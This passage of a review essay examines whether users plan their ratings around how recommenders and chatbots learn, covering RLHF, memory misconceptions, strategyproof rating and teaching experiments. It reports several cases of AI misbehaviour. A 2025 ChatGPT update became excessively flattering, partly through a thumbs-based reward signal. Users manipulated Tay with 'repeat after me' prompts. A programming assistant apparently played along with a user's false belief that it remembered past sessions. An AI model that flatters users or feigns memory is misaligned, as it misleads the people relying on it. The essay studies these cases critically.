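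Whether TikTok users choose the wrong control depends on what they want. Based on the cooking test, a user who skips cooking videos will see about 32 of them in the next 200 videos, compared with about 10 if she uses "Not Interested". Pressing the button ten times spares her 22 videos. If she would have flicked past each in a second or two, she saves less than a minute and may reasonably not bother. But if the videos are about dieting and upset her, relying on skipping is a serious mistake.

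Later models make weaker assumptions. Couto and colleagues describe some in which people learn from imperfect information or copy one another. In their own model, strategies spread through a population according to how well they have worked, so nobody has to know the algorithm or calculate a best response. This seems closer to the behavior of DeVito and colleagues' interviewees, who learned from friends and kept whatever worked.

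### A plan or a rule of thumb

Many people seem to follow a simple rule that they may have worked out years ago or heard from a friend, such as never liking anything they don't want to see more of.

Following a rule and planning afresh lead to different choices only in unusual cases. Suppose a user's rule is to skip whatever she doesn't want repeated. She would skip the cat video even with only two videos left to watch, while a planner would watch and enjoy it. Cen and colleagues can't distinguish the two because their model assumes that the user chooses a policy before the first item and applies it throughout.

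Some of their results do suggest that people followed rules. People who were not going to get recommendations still reacted to the description of the algorithm. So did people who said afterwards that they hadn't changed how they used the player, which would be odd if they had thought about the algorithm at each song. Expecting recommendations also had a larger effect on likes among frequent users of music services. These users have had more time to form habits, but they probably also care more about getting good recommendations.

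But the rules can't be very rigid, because people dropped the habit of pressing "like" within minutes of hearing that listening time mattered more. They may have been following a more general rule of using whichever signal the algorithm responds to. That rule requires a belief about the algorithm, but people only have to consult the belief when they hear something new.

Private browsing is better evidence that people keep the algorithm in mind. Several participants told Cen and colleagues that they open a private window when they want to look at something without affecting their recommendations or adverts. They hold back only where they think the service can learn from them. This resembles the fourth sign of planning, in which labels go back to normal when training stops. But the evidence is self-reported, and people could also open a private window out of habit or to hide a search from someone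 who shares their computer.

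## What people think a chatbot learns from them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (neural networks that produce text), also collect labels, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A TikTok user who skips cooking videos may see fewer of them within the next 200 videos, but someone who rates a chatbot's answer sees nothing change, so they have very little evidence about how the chatbot learns.

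### How a rating can reach the chatbot

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) outline in *Constraining Participation*. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. A scoring model learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

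The scoring model gives each answer a score, s. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

If both answers have the same score, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, it is about 73%. Suppose a user prefers B anyway. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's, in proportion to how unlikely her choice seemed. With a step size of 0.1, each score moves by 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073, and the predicted chance of someone preferring A falls to about 70%. If she had preferred A, as the model expected, each score would have moved by only 0.027. (A real scoring model adjusts its parameters instead, so the scores of other answers shift too.)

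One person's choice is normally a tiny part of the data. If 1,000 people have compared these two answers and 731 preferred A, one more vote for B takes A's share from 73.1% to 73.0%. The chatbot changes only after the company retrains it and releases the result, along with any other changes the company has made. In the formula from the first section, U(θ, x, y) is almost the same whichever label y the person gives, so a selfish planner would hardly bother to rate anything.

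Ratings can still matter in large numbers. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users, together with other comparisons, to make GPT-4 less prone to false statements than GPT-3.5. Ratings can also do harm. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recount in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said one cause was a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The people who gave those ratings may simply have liked the answers. To foresee the problem, they would have had to think about the combined effect of many such ratings on the chatbot.

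Users rarely find out what happened to their feedback. Some products that Frik and colleagues examined acknowledge a rating only with a tick that fades away. Of 152 people who had sent ChatGPT written feedback, only 11% told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they had heard back from OpenAI. Under these conditions, people can easily keep a wrong mental model because they rarely see a prediction based on it fail.

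### Ratings, training data and whose chatbot it is

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked 19 chatbot users to explain what happened to the text they typed. Eight thought the system used their text to judge whether an answer had satisfied them. One of the eight imagined human reviewers marking old answers as good or bad to decide whether to reuse them. Ten thought their text itself became training data. The last person did not give a clear answer.

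Both beliefs are partly right, since a company can learn from people's reactions and also train on their words. But they lead to different predictions. A user might give a thumbs up to a flattering comment on a poem. If she thinks the system stores popular answers and reuses them for similar questions, she would expect her rating to affect only later questions about poems. But a scoring model trained on that rating might give higher scores to flattery in answers about anything.

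Of the ten people who thought their text became training data, eight believed it would improve a model that everyone used and two a personal one. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support and found the same confusion. One respondent was unsure whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot".

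Whether people think a chatbot learns only from them or from everyone matters a good deal for planning. If the chatbot is personal, every label counts and the teacher gets all the benefit. If it is shared, she is one of millions of people training it, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. One of the two people who believed in a personal model avoided sharing her ChatGPT account because she thought other people's messages would spoil its training. Protecting it from bad data this way is a kind of planning, though her U was probably wrong.

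Other people planned to keep the chatbot from learning from their words. The same woman hesitated to have ChatGPT review her short stories, in case it gave other users something based on them. A man with an unpublished paper pasted in only a few sentences at a time so that the system could not remember all of it. Unlike most users, he had seen a model reproduce somebody's data. He had once typed a classmate's name into a program with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, switched on, and it had filled in the classmate's school ID.

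Several participants gave ChatGPT false information, such as a fake name or the wrong college, to protect their privacy rather than to change how the chatbot would behave. Counting false statements would therefore be a poor way to measure how often people try to steer it.

It is also unclear how much people think about any of this outside an interview, because people asked for a mental model will usually give one, even if they have just made it up. One participant, asked how ChatGPT produces its answers, described it as a black box and added, "I never thought about that before".

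### Memory is not training

People also confuse training with memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a chatbot's information can be. The table adds what a user might notice in each case.

| Where the information is | What changes it | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, another name for its parameters | The company trains the model | A new version behaves differently for everyone |
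| The current conversation | Each new message | The next answer takes the message into account |
| Memory stored outside the model | The product saves text and later adds it to a prompt | The chatbot mentions something from an earlier conversation |

A chatbot's weights do not change during ordinary use. If it stops using bullet points after a user complains, it is responding to the complaint in the conversation and has not learned anything permanent. But to the user, this looks very much like learning. The other person in the 2023 interviews who believed in a personal model came to believe this because ChatGPT's answers improved a lot during a conversation.

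She would be less wrong today, since ChatGPT can now save details from one conversation and use them in another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about this feature for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought the company labelled their old chats and retrained the model on them. One participant guessed that the system picks out points worth remembering and stores them separately, which is close to how it works. Many admitted they did not know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

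A mistaken belief about memory can still lead to sensible behaviour. People who thought the chatbot forgot everything between conversations would start a new one when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This works as long as the product has not saved the instruction. The opposite mistake wastes more effort. Someone who believes her corrections permanently retrain the model may explain the same thing for weeks, when a line in the chatbot's saved memory would have been enough.

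Chatbots sometimes encourage the mistaken belief that they remember earlier sessions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who wrote as if the assistant did. One asked it to finish code that "you and i were working on earlier", then grew frustrated when the assistant described the code in general terms. In another case, the assistant appeared to go along with the belief and asked whether the user would like to continue the conversation.

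Kwesi and colleagues asked about memory and training separately. Each person rated how four of nine privacy controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional conversations. A switch for memory came sixth and an opt-out from training came eighth, but the gap between them was small compared with the uncertainty. The written answers are more informative. People saw a drawback to switching off memory, because the chatbot would no longer know them. Many said they did not understand what the training opt-out would do.

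### Rating, staying silent and opting out

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% had used the thumbs buttons. Just over half of those said they used the buttons at least about half of the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are old, and they are almost certainly too high for users in general because the researchers were looking for people who gave feedback. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study, measured behaviour directly in Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers. People rated about 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations included a rating.

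People who sent written feedback to ChatGPT most often said their main reason was to contribute to AI development. These people believe their feedback will improve the system, but they may have no idea how. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Among 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features, the most common explanation was that they had not known about them, so we can't tell from their lack of feedback whether they wanted to teach the system.

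Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try out a feedback tool for the site's AI features. Some immediately saw that their feedback could help train the AI, while others doubted that anyone would read it. Several thought the company was more likely to act if they both chose a category and wrote a comment, since the category would help send the feedback to the right people and the comment would give the details. These participants chose their feedback for its consequences, but they pictured staff sorting and reading messages. Someone with this model has no reason to ask what a learning algorithm would generalise from their rating.

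People also disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below a single generated item referred to that item, and others thought they referred to the whole feature. If a user gives a thumbs down because she dislikes having AI descriptions on eBay at all, and the company treats it as a rating of one description of a lamp, the learner learns the wrong thing from an honest label. In the notation used earlier, she and the company disagree about x.

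People also give feedback in the messages they type. Programmers using Cider Chat sometimes wrote things like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" A company can use these complaints as training data, but the person who writes one presumably wants a better answer right away. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training a model on this kind of feedback improved its results on one test but not on a harder one. This mixed result might be because users aren't trying to teach the model, though it could also be because they want different things.

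People who opt out of training choose not to teach the model at all. Of the 19 people in the 2023 interviews, 14 did not know they could opt out. The easiest setting to find also turned off chat history, which several people wanted to keep. So leaving training on did not mean that someone wanted to shape the model. In the 2026 survey, 14% of those asked about the opt-out had used it for emotional conversations. Some objected to supplying valuable data for free, and others doubted that the opt-out would work as described.

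One of the 19 had a different reason. He liked to test ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things", and wished he had a button to mark those conversations as unsuitable for training because they "would just make the AI go insane". He had considered how learning from his messages would change the model, and wanted to withhold the harmful ones for everybody's sake. This wish is the clearest case of planning in these interviews.

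### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. Treiman and colleagues cite the episode as a case of users intentionally training an AI, which would make it a rare example of large-scale teaching outside the laboratory. The strength of the example depends on how much Tay actually learned.

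Users had reason to think that Tay learned. Its Twitter profile described it as getting smarter as people talked to it, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Microsoft's first statement, quoted in Ingram (2016), also attributed Tay's inappropriate replies to learning. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters from the message boards 4chan and 8chan had started offensive conversations with it, and that Tay based its own messages on what it learned from them.

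But Tay would also repeat any sentence if a user told it to "repeat after me". A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, found from a review of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets that many of the nastiest were copies of this sort. Another report there describes the ability as a built-in function, but *Tay (chatbot)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, states that nobody outside the company knows whether it was built in or learned.

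Tay did post some offensive tweets without being commanded to. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Both reports give this example, and the second treats it as something Tay had picked up from trolls. That is plausible, but the reply could also have come from text that Microsoft used before the launch. To settle this, someone would have to compare Tay's replies before and after the trolls arrived.

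Much of Tay's worst output was probably repetition, though a smaller, unknown part may have been learned. This makes Tay weaker evidence that people plan around how an AI learns. A person who types "repeat after me" and then a slur needs to know only that the bot will copy it. They immediately get a screenshot to show friends, and the trick would work just as well on a bot that never learned anything. A person who sends Tay slurs in ordinary conversation, hoping it will later use them on strangers, is trying to train it and is relying on a belief about how it learns. Tay's profile had more or less supplied that belief.

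### Raters who exaggerate

Theorists worry about a subtler kind of manipulation. Suppose three people rate how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8, and the company uses the average, which is 5. If the third person claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.67, which is closer to the 8 he really wants. The first person can respond by claiming 0, which brings the average back to 5 and leaves two of the three ratings false with nobody better off.

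A median removes the temptation to exaggerate. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third person says 10. He could only lower it, by answering below 5, and he wants it higher. Similarly, the first person could only raise it and wants it lower. The second person already has the result she wants, so none of the three gains by being dishonest.

A rater who chooses between two answers can't indicate how strongly he prefers one, but he can still exaggerate by choosing too consistently. Under the preference formula, someone whose true scores for two styles of answer differ by 0.4 would choose the better style about 60% of the time. If he chooses it 95% of the time instead, a learner that infers his scores from his choices will estimate the difference at about 2.9.

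*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer. A rater who exaggerates can't shift the median as far as they could shift an average. The protection is only approximate, partly because the estimates contain errors and partly because the method chooses cautiously within the margins of error, which can be wide.

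It is unclear how often real raters exaggerate. The proof is about what they could gain by it, and the surveys of chatbot users are mostly about why people give or withhold feedback. The nearest example is the YouTube user in the survey by Cen and colleagues who clicked "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, but that person had their own feed to protect. With 1,000 raters, claiming 10 instead of 8 moves the average by 0.002, so a lone rater has little reason to lie. An organised group of 100 could move it by 0.2. Paid raters may not care how the chatbot turns out, and a company can instruct them to answer the way its algorithm assumes.

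To test directly for exaggeration, researchers could put people in groups of three, show them one another's honest preferences, and tell half the groups that the chatbot will use the average of their answers and the other half that it will use the median. If the people with the highest and lowest preferences in a group plan, they should overstate their views under the average and answer honestly under the median. People who always pick extreme numbers, or who just enjoy having strong opinions, would answer the same way under both rules.

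## What changes when people are taught how the algorithm works

If people plan with a mental model of the learner, teaching them how it works should change the labels they give. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, music listeners changed how often they pressed "like" after hearing one new fact about the algorithm. Other researchers have taught people much more.

A lesson about the algorithm can change people's labels for different reasons. They may understand the learner better and use that understanding to plan. They may pick up a rule, such as "use unusual words", and follow it without predicting anything, as people could with the recipe for teaching cartoon faces. Or they may just do what the researcher seems to want.

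### Fifteen extra minutes about a radio station

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio called AuPair and had 62 people use it for five days. Only one of the 62 was familiar with computer science. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, complaining that a song was too mellow, or adding a guideline such as "strongly prefer garage rock artists".

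Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how the program measured features of the sound, where it found words that describe artists, and how it used those words to decide which artists were similar.

The program weighted the words by a standard method called tf-idf, which multiplies how often a word appears in descriptions of an artist by how rare the word is across all artists. A common measure of rarity is log₁₀(N / n), where N is the number of artists and n is the number whose descriptions contain the word. Suppose 2,650 of 5,300 artists have "oldies" in their descriptions and 53 have "Merseybeat". The rarity of "oldies" is 0.3 and that of "Merseybeat" is 2, so each mention of "Merseybeat" counts nearly seven times as much. A listener who wants more music like the Beatles might reasonably ask for oldies, but one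 who knows how the weighting works should ask for Merseybeat, which narrows the search much more.

The researchers asked six questions to measure how sound people's mental models were. Each question described something a listener might want from a station and offered four actions that might achieve it. People also indicated their confidence by reporting how many of the answers they could rule out. A correct answer earned 1 to 4 points, depending on that confidence, and a wrong answer lost the same number, so total scores could range from −24 to +24. These questions come close to testing forward simulation, though someone could also answer them correctly by remembering a tip from the tutorial.

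The people who had the extra lesson scored higher straight afterwards (p = 0.004) and again five days later (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed detectably in between, so the lesson's effect lasted, and using the radio did not make up for missing it. Yet the people without the lesson became more confident in their own account of how the radio chose songs. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3.

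It is less clear that the lesson helped people correct the radio. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists at the end (p = 0.13), and people with sounder mental models were not detectably more satisfied. Satisfaction is an imprecise measure of how well people corrected the radio, because some wanted music that its library didn't have.

Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much each person's score changed over the five days. People whose scores improved most were more likely to feel that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), although the change in score explained only 7% of the variation in that feeling. They also spent less time using the radio. Among people who had the extra lesson, those who improved more had made more adjustments (correlation 0.39), but the other group showed no such link (0.01). The researchers conclude that improving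 an already sound mental model makes people better at correcting the system.

This is fairly weak evidence. With groups of 30 and 32, correlations of 0.39 and 0.01 are not detectably different (p is about 0.13). Making adjustments may also have taught people how the radio worked, rather than the reverse. The researchers controlled who got the lesson but not whose understanding improved later, so comparing the two groups gives better evidence of cause and effect. That comparison shows no clear benefit for the playlists.

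The software recorded which controls people used, but Kulesza and colleagues don't report whether people who had the lesson asked for more specific words. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether the lesson changed anyone's labels.

### Correcting the words that a classifier uses

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, had the system itself explain how it worked. The system, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

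Of these, 37 could correct the program only by labelling messages. The other 40 could also see why the program had made each prediction, and could add words to its list, remove them or change their importance.

The program used a method called naive Bayes, which gives each folder a score for a message:

score = Pr(folder) × Pr(first word | folder) × Pr(second word | folder) × …

Pr(folder) is the share of the labelled messages that are in that folder. The program counts only words on its list, and estimates the probability of each from the labelled messages:

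Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder, and p is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1, added so that a word that has never appeared doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. The sums cover all the words on the list.

To see how a correction works, suppose the list has ten words, which appear a total of 40 times in each folder, and both folders hold the same number of messages. "Ice" appears four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder.

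1. At first, the probability of "ice" is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10 for hockey and 1 / 50 = 0.02 for baseball. If "ice" is the only listed word in a message, the program is 83% confident that the message is about hockey.
2. The user thinks "ice" should count for more and drags its hockey bar upwards. This raises p for "ice" in the hockey folder from 1 to, say, 11.
3. The probability of "ice" for hockey becomes (11 + 4) / (20 + 40) = 0.25, and the program's confidence rises to 93%.
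4. The larger total also makes every other word weaker evidence for hockey. If "player" appears ten times in each folder, its probability for hockey falls from 11/50 to 11/60 and stays at 11/50 for baseball. A message whose only listed word is "player" used to be a toss-up, but the program now leans towards baseball, with 55% confidence.

Few people would foresee the last step, but they didn't need to, because the program marked every prediction that changed after a correction and had an undo button. Users could try something and see the result instead of working it out in their heads.

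Labelling is less precise, because it raises F for every listed word in the message. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, a user files a message from Bob about hockey under "sports" and has to hope the program learns from the topic and not from Bob's name. With the word controls, she can add "hockey" directly.

The table compares the two groups. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others.

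| | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| Gain in accuracy per correction | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final accuracy with the word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final accuracy when the classifier used every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each correction helped about twice as much when people had the word controls. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 8.2, including most of the program's original ten. But the people who could only label had better classifiers once the researchers let the program use every word, because they had supplied nearly four times as many labels. So the controls are most useful when labels are scarce.

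The analysis that included every word ignored changes to the word list and used only people's labels. People who had the explanations still did at least as well as the others after the same number of corrections, which suggests that they chose more useful messages to label. This is the study's best sign that the explanations affected the labels themselves. People who had the explanations may have understood the classifier better, or the program may have led them to useful messages by displaying its confidence in each prediction.

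### What the test of understanding measured

For the test, everyone read three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that the classifier had been trained only on these. They then predicted how it would sort 12 new messages and explained why, which is a good test of forward simulation.

Unfortunately, the researchers gave a list of the classifier's important words only to the people who had used the explanations. Most of the difference in scores came from questions about words with no obvious link to either sport. The group with the list scored 6.8 out of 8 on these, and the other group scored 2.8, but people could have read the answers off the list. The list didn't show that the classifier also favours the folder with more messages. The groups' scores on that part, 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, were not detectably different, even though the program had displayed the effect of folder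 size beside every prediction. People seem to have learned that odd words can matter, or at least to look at the list, without learning the whole update rule.

People who scored higher on the test also tended to have more accurate classifiers (correlation of 0.28). But the researchers calculated this across both groups, and the group with explanations did better on both measures. That difference would produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference to anyone's corrections.

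The larger problem is that one group got both the explanations and the word controls. A third group with explanations but no new controls would show the effect of understanding alone. If people in that group avoided labelling Bob's messages when his name might mislead the classifier, they would be using what they had learned about it to plan their labels.

### Total reward and regret

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to answer the way an algorithm already assumes they do. Participants watched pairs of short journeys by a delivery van on a grid and chose the better journey in each pair. An algorithm can infer from these choices how many points each feature of the grid is worth, but only by assuming a rule that people use to choose.

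The most common assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher total reward, meaning the sum of the points earned along it. (The technical name is partial return.) The main alternative is that they prefer the path with less regret. In a game without chance events,

regret = best possible total from the start − (total reward on the path + best possible total from its end).

Regret is therefore the number of points the van has lost for good by taking this path instead of the best one.

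Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and then disappears, and reaching the goal adds 50. The van starts six moves from the goal, so its highest possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. One path goes three squares away from the goal and picks up three coins, while the other goes three squares towards the goal and picks up none.

| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3 − 3 = 0 | −3 |
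| Best possible total from the end of the path | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best possible final score | 0 + 41 = 41 | −3 + 47 = 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 41 = 3 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Total reward favours the coin path by 3 points, and regret favours the direct path by 3 points. With the preference formula used for chatbots, a 3-point difference means people should choose the favoured path about 95% of the time. If someone chooses the direct path because it leads to the goal, an algorithm that assumes people choose by regret interprets the choice correctly. One that assumes they choose by total reward will tend to infer, wrongly, that empty road is worth more than coins.

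People's choices seem to follow regret more closely than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted choices better, and suggested that designers could nudge people towards choosing by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two paths both have a total reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4. Total reward predicts no preference between them, but the researchers suspect that most readers would choose the path with lower regret.

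### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people towards one rule or the other. Everyone first learned what each feature of the grid was worth and practised driving the van.

In the first experiment, 124 people saw each path's total reward, its regret, or no score. Nobody told them to use the score.

The second experiment trained people, with ten in each group. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the total reward. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is highest on the path with the least regret. The researchers told both groups that the path with the higher score was always better, gave them feedback on practice pairs, and warned them against using the other group's rule. They then asked both groups which path had the higher score, and asked the control group which path they preferred.

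The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage preferences based on total reward. The other answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage preferences based on regret.

The table shows how often people chose the path favoured by the rule the researchers were aiming for. It includes a later experiment in which people trained with the van, then judged paths in a new game with a spaceship and different point values.

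| Intervention | Total reward: control group | Total reward: after the intervention | Regret: control group | Regret: after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the score and training them both moved their choices towards either rule when they stayed in the same game. Rewording the question worked only for total reward, and it can have unintended effects. In a game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up, but this moved choices detectably towards regret instead of the rule they intended.

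The numbers for training and rewording are less certain than they look. The statistical tests treated every choice as separate evidence, but each group had only nine or ten people, who made about 50 choices each. In the training experiment, the researchers also removed people who had misunderstood the game or not paid attention: 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the total-reward group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

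Following the assumed rule didn't always help the algorithm. With choices from people trained on regret, the algorithm more often learned point values that led to near-perfect driving. With choices from people trained on total reward, it did worse than with the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to missing comparisons between paths that reach the goal and paths that don't. The results improved when they added 50 such comparisons with artificial answers. A teacher may label exactly as the algorithm assumes and still teach it badly if the examples leave out comparisons it needs.

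### Understanding, rules and compliance

Participants in these experiments could do the tasks without a mental model of how the algorithm learns. The training taught them to score paths, not to predict what an algorithm would infer from their choices. So the results show that people can quickly adopt a new labelling rule, but they show little about whether people plan with such a model.

In all three main experiments, the group that the researchers had pushed towards a rule made the choices that fitted it best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that their interventions merely taught people more about the point values. If that were so, one group's choices should have fitted both rules better than everyone else's. This is a good answer, but the result doesn't distinguish people who accepted a rule from people who only complied with it.

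Some people may have followed their rule because they were taught it, not because they agreed with it. People trained on total reward rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. Those asked which path had the highest score so far were answering an arithmetic question rather than reporting a preference. Showing the score without instructions provides somewhat better evidence, although putting a number beside each path is a strong hint that the score matters.

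After the training, the researchers could also ask people which path they prefer, which would help distinguish those who accepted the rule from those who only complied with it. Those who only complied should go back to their old choices.

Researchers could test for planning by describing the algorithm's assumption without telling people which path to choose. Half would hear that the algorithm assumes people always choose the path with more points so far, and the other half that it assumes people choose the path with the better possible final score. Everyone's goal would be to teach it the true point values. A planner should use the description to work out that the coin path is the better choice in the first case and the direct path in the second.

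Compliance is less likely to explain the results of the radio study, because the lesson explained how the program worked and participants couldn't answer the questions about it correctly just by trying to please the researchers. But the study can't distinguish people who understand how the radio weights words from those who have memorised that rare words work well. With EluciDebug, it is hard to separate the effect of understanding the system from the effect of having better tools.

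### Whether the lessons carry over

Only the radio lesson was tested after several days, and people still remembered it. Training on total reward carried over from the van game to the spaceship game within the same session, while training on regret had no detectable effect there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on total reward, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7. The control group also chose the path with less regret 73% of the time without training, which left less room for improvement.

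Training in how to demonstrate physical skills can also carry over to new ones. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, guided novices in teaching a robot a movement with eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they practised, and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen during training. The novices may have understood how the robot learns, or just picked up a way of demonstrating that suits many movements.

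Asking teachers what they are trying to do can show whether those who choose a poor example have a different kind of learner in mind. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups of 50 people teach a virtual robot to solve a number puzzle. The teachers state their intention at each of 25 steps, and the robot demonstrates what it knows after every fifth step. The groups differ in whether they get feedback on their teaching and whether that feedback takes their intention into account.

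In all these studies, people applied what they had learned to a new task at most, never to a learner with a different update rule. Suppose someone who has learned to ask the radio for Merseybeat switches to a service that gives every word the same weight, however rare. If she remembers only that rare words work well, she will keep using them. But if she understands why they worked and hears that the new service is different, she should choose whichever word best describes the music.
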